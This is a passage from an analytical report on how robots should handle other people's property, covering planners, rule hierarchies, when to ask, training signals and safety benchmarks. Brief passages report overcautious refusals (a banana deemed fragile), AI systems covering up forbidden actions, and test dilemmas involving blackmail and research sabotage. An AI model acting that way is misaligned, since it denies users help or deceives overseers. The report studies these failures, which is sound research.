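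Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin (2020), in *Modeling a Social Placement Cost to Extend Navigation Among Movable Obstacles*, then calculated a social cost directly from the floor plan. An object costs more in the middle of a passage than at the side, and more in a narrow passage than in a wide one. To choose where to put the object, the robot looks for a low value of

(10 × carrying distance + 2 × distance to the robot's goal + 15 × social cost) / 27

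with each quantity scaled from 0 to 1. Here are invented figures for three places where a robot might put the bicycle:

| Place | Carrying distance | Distance to goal | Social cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow doorway beside it | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.59 |
| A wide recess in the corridor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| The basement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |

The robot would put the bicycle in the recess. If the recess was full, it would take the bicycle to the basement, because the formula has a term for blocking people's way but none for whether the owner can find her bicycle.

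Planners from 2025 and 2026 are better at judging physical effort. *Pushing Through Clutter With Movability Awareness of Blocking Obstacles* (2025) rates obstacles on a continuous scale of movability instead of classing them as movable or fixed. *Manipulation Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete Contact Pushing* (2026) counts both the length of the route and the work of pushing. Among these newer methods, only *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025) includes a social penalty, which is based on how close the robot comes to people while carrying something.

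*CoReLIN* (Vashisth, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model decide which objects to move and where. The model receives estimates of the time needed, including five seconds each to pick up and put down an object, and of how many shortest routes pass through the object's position. Since the robot will have more tasks later, permanently clearing a busy spot can save time overall. A bicycle that blocks a whole corridor would score very highly on the route estimate, which gives the robot a reason to choose variant B. The language model might use common sense and leave the bicycle where it is, but nothing in the estimates would make it do so.

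The planner in *Navigate or Relocate?* (Zhang, Zhu and Kantaros, 2026) is more restrained. It calculates one route that treats movable objects as fixed and another that treats them as absent, and it assumes that unexplored space is clear. The robot moves an object only if doing so opens a route that it could not otherwise take. If it knows a way round, it goes that way, however long the detour. This is close to the law of necessity's requirement to use the less harmful method. But the planner decides by type which objects are movable, so it treats the neighbour's bicycle the same as the principal's.

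Making these planners account for the owner would not be difficult mathematically. A designer could exclude anything the robot has no permission to move, count the owner's expected loss against each remaining move, and include the trip to put the object back. It is harder to estimate whether the robot has permission and how much the owner would lose.

### Principles in ordinary language

Many robots now use language models, so a designer can also write the rule as a sentence. The best-known early example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, from a 1942 story, which require a robot to prevent harm to humans, then to obey orders, then to protect itself. The laws do not mention property, so a robot that followed them would cut the neighbour's lock whenever someone told it to, unless the loss of a lock counts as harm to a human.

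*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, starts from Asimov and automatically generates and amends sets of rules, called constitutions. The amendments tend to make the rules more general. A general rule such as "respect other people's property" covers prams and coats, which "do not move the neighbour's bicycle" leaves out, but a robot could not tell from it whether moving something half a metre is disrespectful.

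Parts of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's language models should behave, would also suit a household robot. It lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes, and it calls for clarifying questions where appropriate and extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". That phrase does not specify whose losses matter, or how much.

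The document also ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its adjustable "system" rules, then instructions from developers and then those from users. Text that the model comes across, including text in an image, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. If a robot used this ranking unchanged, a note on the saddle reading "please don't move" would not bind it, but the resident's order to clear the corridor would. The ranking protects the principal from a stranger who puts up a sign telling the robot to hand over the principal's keys, but it also places the resident's order above the owner's note, which is the reverse of property law. A robot maker could correct this by adding a rule that gives owners authority over their own things and that users cannot override.

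The property rule should include the exception for necessity, so that it never conflicts with a rule about saving lives. OpenAI's default is inaction when two root rules conflict, so a robot with one root rule against damaging property and another in favour of saving lives would do nothing in variant D.

### When to ask

All four methods leave some cases uncertain, and the robot then has to decide whether to ask. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to avoid exceeds the cost of delay and interruption:

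q × p × L > C

p is the probability that acting without asking would be a mistake, and L is the loss from that mistake. q is the chance that asking produces a correct answer in time, and C is the cost of the delay and the interruption.

Suppose a robot is tidying the hall after a party and finds an old coat. It is 90% sure that this is the one its principal wants to give to charity, so p is 0.1. If it is a guest's coat, giving it away would cost the guest $150. Sending everyone a photograph would cause interruption and delay valued at $1.50 and has an 80% chance of settling whose coat it is. The expected loss avoided is 0.8 × 0.1 × $150 = $12, which is more than $1.50, so the robot should ask.

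If the robot only plans to hang the coat in a wardrobe, a mistake costs the guest perhaps $3 in time spent searching. Asking would then avoid a loss of $0.24 on average, which is too little to justify the message. Asking is worthwhile when p exceeds C / (q × L), which is 1.25% for the charity bag and 62.5% for the wardrobe. A single obedience threshold, like the one in Tan and colleagues' system, cannot suit both acts.

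At three in the morning the message might cost $20, so the robot should not send it and should leave the coat on its hook until breakfast. It should also save up its questions, because people who receive twenty photographs will stop looking at them, which lowers q.

The calculation applies only when the robot already has some evidence of permission, such as custom or a reasonable belief that the coat is the principal's. It does not let the robot take something it knows is a stranger's just to avoid the nuisance of knocking. Robots may also need explicit training in asking. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, agents trained on examples of bad actions never learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

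### An ordered procedure

A single procedure can combine these methods. It starts when the robot's plan involves touching something, so a robot that already sees a clear way around does not need it.

1. Identify the owner. The robot estimates who owns the thing and who possesses it. If it cannot tell, it assumes that the thing belongs to a third party.
2. Check permission. This can come from the owner's words or conduct, from custom, or from someone with authority over the thing. The principal's order is enough only for the principal's own things.
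3. Ask. If the robot has no permission, it asks the owner. If its evidence of permission is weak, it uses the calculation above. In an emergency it keeps working while it waits for an answer.
4. Look for a less intrusive route, such as another staircase, a short wait or a smaller move.
5. Weigh. If the robot still has no permission, only a serious and imminent danger can justify going on, and the benefit must also pass the proportionality test. Otherwise the robot stops and tells its principal.
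6. Act reversibly. The robot photographs the scene if there is time, and chooses the method that is easiest to undo.
7. Restore the thing to its place and condition as soon as the reason for moving it has ended.
8. Report to the owner what happened and who will pay for any damage.

In variant A, the lock suggests that somebody in the building possesses the bicycle, and the resident can confirm that it belongs to a neighbour. Whether the robot may move it without asking then depends on custom. If people in the building know and accept that robots move bicycles and put them back, the robot has permission. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this neighbour would mind, and that the move would then cost her $20. Knocking could save at most the expected loss of $0.40, so it is not worthwhile. The robot photographs the bicycle, moves it, goes past, puts it back and logs the move. Without such a custom,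 the robot has to knock. If nobody answers and there is no other way through, it stops at step 5, because late groceries are not a serious danger.

A custom of shifting bicycles half a metre does not cover carrying them to the basement, so in variant B the robot has to ask. The neighbour might say yes, especially if she was going to take the bicycle down anyway. If she does not answer, step 4 rules out the basement because the half-metre move in variant A would get the groceries through, though that move needs its own permission.

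Few buildings have a custom of cutting locks. In variant C, the robot knocks, gets no answer and finds no other staircase. It then stops at step 5, as in variant A, and tells the resident.

In variant D, the robot must do steps 3 and 4 together, asking for the key and looking for a way past while it fetches the bolt cutters. The danger to an unresponsive person easily passes step 5, so the robot would not stop if the neighbour shouted a refusal through the door, though it might if the neighbour offered to bring the key within seconds. The robot leaves steps 7 and 8 until somebody else is looking after the casualty.

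## Can the rule be trained, and how well do present systems follow it?

Several steps of that procedure depend on judgments that a designer cannot fully write down, such as whether people in a building accept robots moving their bicycles, or whether a coat looks abandoned. A robot maker would have to train a model to make these judgments. Training needs examples and some signal of which actions were right, and every available signal fails to catch some wrong actions when the objects belong to other people.

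### Where the examples could come from

The simplest training signal is a demonstration. Someone does a chore while wearing a camera, or steers a robot through it, and training makes the model more likely to do what the person did. Demonstrations teach skills that are hard to describe, such as how to lean a bicycle so it won't fall over, but they don't show why the person was allowed to act. Someone filmed carrying a bicycle down to a basement might own it, or might have asked its owner the day before. People who film chores at home mostly handle their own belongings, so a model could learn from thousands of hours of video in which nobody needed permission. Emergencies would hardly appear, because people are rarely filming when they break a lock to reach someone who is injured.

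A robot may not be able to tell from a correction why the person objects. "Put that back" could mean that the object is hers, that it is fragile, or that she was about to use it. Corrections are also biased in two directions. Owners don't correct moves they never notice, which makes the robot too bold. They also rarely complain about help they didn't know they could have had, so a robot trained only to avoid complaints could do well by touching as little as possible. For example, if a robot sees a guest's coat sliding onto a heater and leaves it alone, the guest may never find out that the robot was there. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

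A maker can also pay people to rate scenes. Typically, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the maker trains the robot's model to get high predicted ratings. Ratings can cover rare emergencies that nobody has filmed. But the raters don't own the property, so they lose nothing if the robot cuts the lock, and they cannot know what the bicycle means to its owner.

Ordinary quality control can make this worse. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had five people label each injury scenario for a test of physical safety, and discarded scenarios on which the labellers disagreed too much. That is sensible for judging whether a child with a pill in his mouth might be poisoned. But if five people disagree about whether a robot may move a neighbour's bicycle, their disagreement is worth keeping, because it suggests that custom does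 not settle the matter and the robot should ask.

Court decisions could serve as labelled training cases because each sets out facts and a reasoned result. They could teach a model why keeping a hat for three months is worse than returning it on the pavement. But they over-represent disputes. Suppose people in a city move each other's things a million times a year, 20 of those moves lead to a published judgment, and 12 of those judgments go against the mover. A model that took its base rate from the judgments would estimate a 60% chance that any given move was wrongful.

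The outcome of a case can also be the wrong label. The owners of the *Reynolds* had to pay although the crew was not at fault, so a model trained on who lost would learn that the crew should have cast off. A model trained on *Intel v. Hamidi* could make the opposite mistake and learn that harmless meddling is permitted, when the court found only that it created no liability. A designer would need separate labels for whether the person was allowed to act and whether they owed payment afterwards.

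Adding written reasons to a training example can help the model learn which features of the scene mattered, which a bare example leaves out. The reasons might explain that the robot left the bicycle upstairs because the neighbour would look for it there in the morning, and because the robot should not make her search for it just to keep the corridor tidy unless she agreed. The danger is that a model learns to write good explanations without acting on them, or to write equally good ones for cutting a lock to save some fish.

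### What the robot benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest in its ASIMOV series of safety tests, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. According to Forkast, it measures whether an AI agent refuses unsafe tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate software or a robot, and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, adds that the test also covers decisions about what a robot can lift and reach, and when to stop.

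Knowing when to ask would help a robot with other people's belongings, but being certain that it can carry a bicycle safely does not give it the right to do so. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. A robot that does well on the test could therefore still take the neighbour's bicycle to the basement without permission.

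The previous version, ASIMOV-2.0, is the test by Jindal and colleagues. They mention damage to property when they define physical safety, but their questions concern injuries to people and the limits of the robot's body. The test has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, based on reports from American emergency departments. The model identifies the likely injury and judges whether a proposed action would make it more or less likely.
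- 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds. The model identifies the danger and the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury.
- 164 images with a stated limit, such as a robot that cannot lift more than 20 kg. The model points to objects that the robot can handle within that limit.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored 74% when they had to judge an action's effect. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. In the image task, the models broke the stated limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. But the gap between text and video matters for property, because a robot sees a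 neighbour's bicycle through a camera, without a written description of who owns it.

Emergency department reports are also a poor source of property cases because they only cover people who needed treatment. They would leave out a case where a robot put someone's bicycle in the basement. They would include the case where a robot tidied away the visitor's walking stick only if the visitor had fallen.

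The original ASIMOV benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested whether models could tell if an instruction was undesirable in a given context. Its questions came from edited photographs, injury reports and invented dilemmas. Without a written constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time. With the best constitution, it scored 87.7% under normal instructions, about four points higher, and 80.9% when the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good. The headline score of 84.3% for that constitution is the average of these two results.

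One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to respect "the privacy and property of others". Under normal instructions, a model using all of the constitution's 64 rules scored 84.0%, 0.4 points more than a model with no constitution. The benchmark has no set of questions about ownership, so this result does not show whether the property rule helped. Another rule in the same constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, which would be disastrous if the only person nearby had collapsed and could not consent.

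In a milder example of excessive caution, a model checking instructions against a constitution during a live demonstration objected to cutting a banana because it counted the banana as fragile. A robot with a vague property rule might similarly refuse to clear its principal's own plates.

Other recent tests also focus on danger. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RoboRisk and uses it to test six models as robot controllers. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Dropping a phone into water is a mistake whoever owns the phone, so the example cannot show whether the model considered ownership. Zhu and colleagues also built a safety system in which a planner and three checking stages share one policy. A designer could try adding a rule about ownership to that policy.

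*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped object. Four of the models refused that instruction in most trials. It also found that models are quickly getting better at handling objects. On four tasks, including stacking bowls and putting an object in a safe, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. As robots become able to do more with the objects they find, their judgment about who owns those objects will matter more.

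*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) counts refusing a safe action as an error, as well as performing an unsafe one. A test of how robots treat property could use the same scoring, because otherwise a robot that never touched anything would get a perfect score. The benchmark's five rules come from an industrial safety standard and protect people working near a humanoid, not their belongings.

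None of these benchmarks appears to test third-party ownership directly, by comparing how a robot treats its principal's things with how it treats a stranger's. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* identifies another gap, reporting no known benchmark that scores whether real robots fulfil real users' intentions from start to finish across several sessions. This matters for property because a robot could pass every test that lasts one afternoon and still ignore an objection a few days after it was made.

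### The mobility aid in the corner

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question in an older study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They told each of four chatbots available in December 2023 that a language model would control a robot with arms. They then gave it a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, and asked it to rate each one as acceptable or unacceptable.

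| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

Moving people's mobility aids into a corner was the only harmful task that all four models accepted, and it was Copilot's only failure. The prompt did not say that the users had agreed, and Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should do this only with the person's permission or where permission is guaranteed. Many wheelchair users liken a broken wheelchair to broken legs, so moving a user's wheelchair away does far more harm than making someone fetch an ordinary object from a few metres away.

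This test involved ownership but did not isolate its effect, because it had no matching task in which the user had asked the robot to move the wheelchair. The chatbots may have ignored the need for permission, or they may have failed to work out that someone who cannot walk cannot fetch a wheelchair from the corner.

Models were also more likely to accept a harmful act when the prompt described the steps without naming the wrong. For example, they might accept an instruction to "collect credit cards" but refuse one to commit "physical theft". Household orders usually describe only the steps. A person may tell a robot to clear the corridor without mentioning that this means removing a neighbour's belongings.

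Asking the chatbots to rate each task's acceptability as well as its difficulty reduced the share of wrong results across harmful and harmless tasks from about a fifth to about an eighth. This gives some support to making a robot's planner answer a separate question about permission before it acts. But Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt only once, on models that are now obsolete, and no robot carried out the tasks.

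Their labels also show how hard it is to write a property test. They counted randomly rearranging the keys on someone's keyboard as an acceptable task because it was a practical joke and caused no physical harm, though they recognised that some people would find it distasteful and that repeating it could amount to harassment. The keyboard's owner might have disagreed with the label, since she would have to put every key back before she could type normally.

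### A test with matched scenes

A better test would use scenes that differ in only one respect. Suppose that a bicycle blocks a corridor, there is no other way through, and nobody in the building has a custom of letting robots move things. The test varies who owns the bicycle, how urgent the errand is, and whether the robot can undo what it does. Based on the procedure in the previous section, the right answers would be:

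| Errand and act | Principal's bicycle | Neighbour's bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Late groceries; shift the bicycle and put it back | Go ahead | Ask her, and stop if she doesn't answer |
| Late groceries; cut the lock | Ask the principal | Ask her, and stop if she doesn't answer |
| Unresponsive person; shift the bicycle and put it back | Go ahead | Go ahead, then tell her |
| Unresponsive person; cut the lock | Go ahead | Go ahead, then secure the bicycle, tell her and arrange payment |

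If the test recorded only whether the robot went ahead without an answer, ownership would make a difference in just the first row. A robot that ignored ownership but handled everything else correctly would still get seven of the eight scenes right, or 87.5%. The test should therefore score matched pairs and give credit only when both answers are right, so that this robot would fail the first pair every time.

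Google DeepMind has used a method that could produce such pairs. To make its injury questions harder, it asked a language model to add a statement to the context that would reverse the right answer. "The bicycle belongs to the woman next door" reverses the answer in the first row. The test would also need other objects and acts, because a model could otherwise just learn to treat bicycles as a special case.

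The labels should come from owners. Volunteers could bring their own belongings to a mock flat and privately write down what they would let a robot do with them. After each trial, the researchers would tell them what the robot had done and ask whether they objected. The researchers could also score what the robot did afterwards, including whether it put the item back in the right place and whether its message was accurate.

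A convincing result would need many trials. If a robot makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. Three hundred perfect trials would show that the error rate was probably below 1%, which would still allow up to 100 wrongful moves a day in the fleet of 10,000 robots described earlier. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 perfect trials, so most of them would have to be run in simulation.

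### Not knowing whose it is

A robot may move the neighbour's bicycle because it mistakes it for the principal's. Researchers have made some progress on this problem since the robot Baxter learned to leave its user's red objects alone. *COOL* (2026) describes a system that learns who owns what by watching people interact with objects. In an office, the researchers gave a robot commands such as "Go to Simba's ball". The robot had to choose the right object from memory and stop within a metre of it, even when two people had similar backpacks or somebody had moved the ball. The researchers ran each of the five tasks ten times.

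A robot that finds Simba's ball can use what it has learned about ownership, but it might still give the ball to somebody else without asking Simba.

The system in *Whose Is This?* (2026) keeps a score for each possible owner of each object, asks questions when it is uncertain, and updates the scores from people's answers. The scores are rough measures of confidence, not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the robot is right nine times in ten. This matters when a robot uses such a score to decide whether to ask. Suppose a mistake would cost a guest $15, a message costs $1.50, and asking has an 80% chance of settling the matter. If the robot takes a score of 0.9 to mean that it is wrong 10% of the time, it will calculate that asking saves $1.20 on average, which is less than the cost of the message, and it won't ask. But if it is actually wrong 30% of the time at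 that score, asking saves $3.60 on average, so it should ask.

### Knowing whose it is and moving it anyway

A robot can also know that a bicycle belongs to a neighbour and still move it because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Better vision would not fix this. Suppose a robot delivering groceries comes across the neighbour's bicycle 100 times and never has permission to move it. It recognises the bicycle as hers 80 times and moves it in 8 of those cases. The other 20 times, it mistakes the bicycle for its principal's and moves it, which brings the total to 28 wrongful moves. If the robot always recognised the bicycle but still moved it one time in ten, there would be 10 wrongful moves.

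Researchers could separate the two failures by running each matched scene twice, once telling the robot who owned the bicycle and once leaving it to work this out from clues, such as a name tag or having seen the neighbour lock it. A robot that moved the bicycle only in the second version would need better perception. If it moved the bicycle in both, the researchers could ask the same model in a separate conversation whether a robot may do this. If the model answered no, that would show it could state the rule but had not followed it.

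Reading the robot's written reasoning might not reveal which failure had occurred. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activations. In principle, these could show whether the model had represented the bicycle as the neighbour's before it sent the command to lift it.

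Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. If a household robot did this, the cover-up would be worse than moving the property. For example, if a robot took the neighbour's bicycle to the basement and left this out of its log, she would not have the record she needed to find it.

### Do cases or reasons generalise better?

No list of training scenes can include every object and every emergency, so a robot has to apply what it has learned to new ones. The best evidence on how to train this comes from language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies fictional dilemmas in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. These dilemmas do not involve robots or property, but a robot that could deliver groceries by cutting someone's lock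 is in a similar position.

Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and did not give in, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used extra instructions to produce new answers more likely to include discussion of the ethics of the situation, and trained the model on those answers with the instructions removed. The rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

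In another dataset, users faced the dilemmas and the AI system advised them. Training on this dataset matched that improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although the dataset looked much less like the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on separate audits.

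This is a reason for robot makers not to train on the benchmark. A model trained on thousands of corridors containing bicycles could get a perfect score on the matched scenes and still stack a housemate's index cards. Some scenes should stay secret, and some should involve objects and rooms that look nothing like the training examples.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, which suggests that training on cases alone may not be enough. Suppose two robots learn from the same thousand scenes in which a robot goes round a neighbour's bicycle. A robot that had first read that property rules exist to prevent damage might carry the bicycle to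 the basement if it could do so without damaging it. One that had read that owners decide what happens to their things would probably ask first.

Some evidence also comes from a task closer to robotics. Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples that reasoned through a robot's physical limits before answering. These models scored higher on safety understanding than all the leading models they had tested. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the other models had not received the same training. Weight limits are also easier to state than customs about other people's property.

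Lindsey is less optimistic about training in general. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found two examples of this. Claude misbehaved more often in the dilemmas when the AI system in the story had another name, which should concern any company that sells a robot under its own brand. Earlier safety training had also consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and adding descriptions of tools to those conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. Makers should therefore include the robot's name and its real commands for lifting and cutting when they train it how to treat property.

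On this evidence, training on reasons generalises better than training on examples alone, but a robot would need both. Kutasov and colleagues think that combining principles with demonstrations works best. The combination matters more for property than for blackmail, because so much about property depends on local custom. A robot can learn from reasons that the neighbour's agreement matters, but it has to learn from examples or from the neighbours whether people on this corridor mind if it moves a bicycle.

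The comparison would be fairly easy to run. One group of models would train on property scenes with only the right action, and another on the same scenes with reasons added, of about the same quality as those in the advice data. Both groups would then face unfamiliar objects and emergencies. The emergencies would be more informative, because if nearly all the training scenes ended with the robot leaving the bicycle alone, the models trained without reasons might learn never to touch one, even to reach a person lying on the floor behind it.
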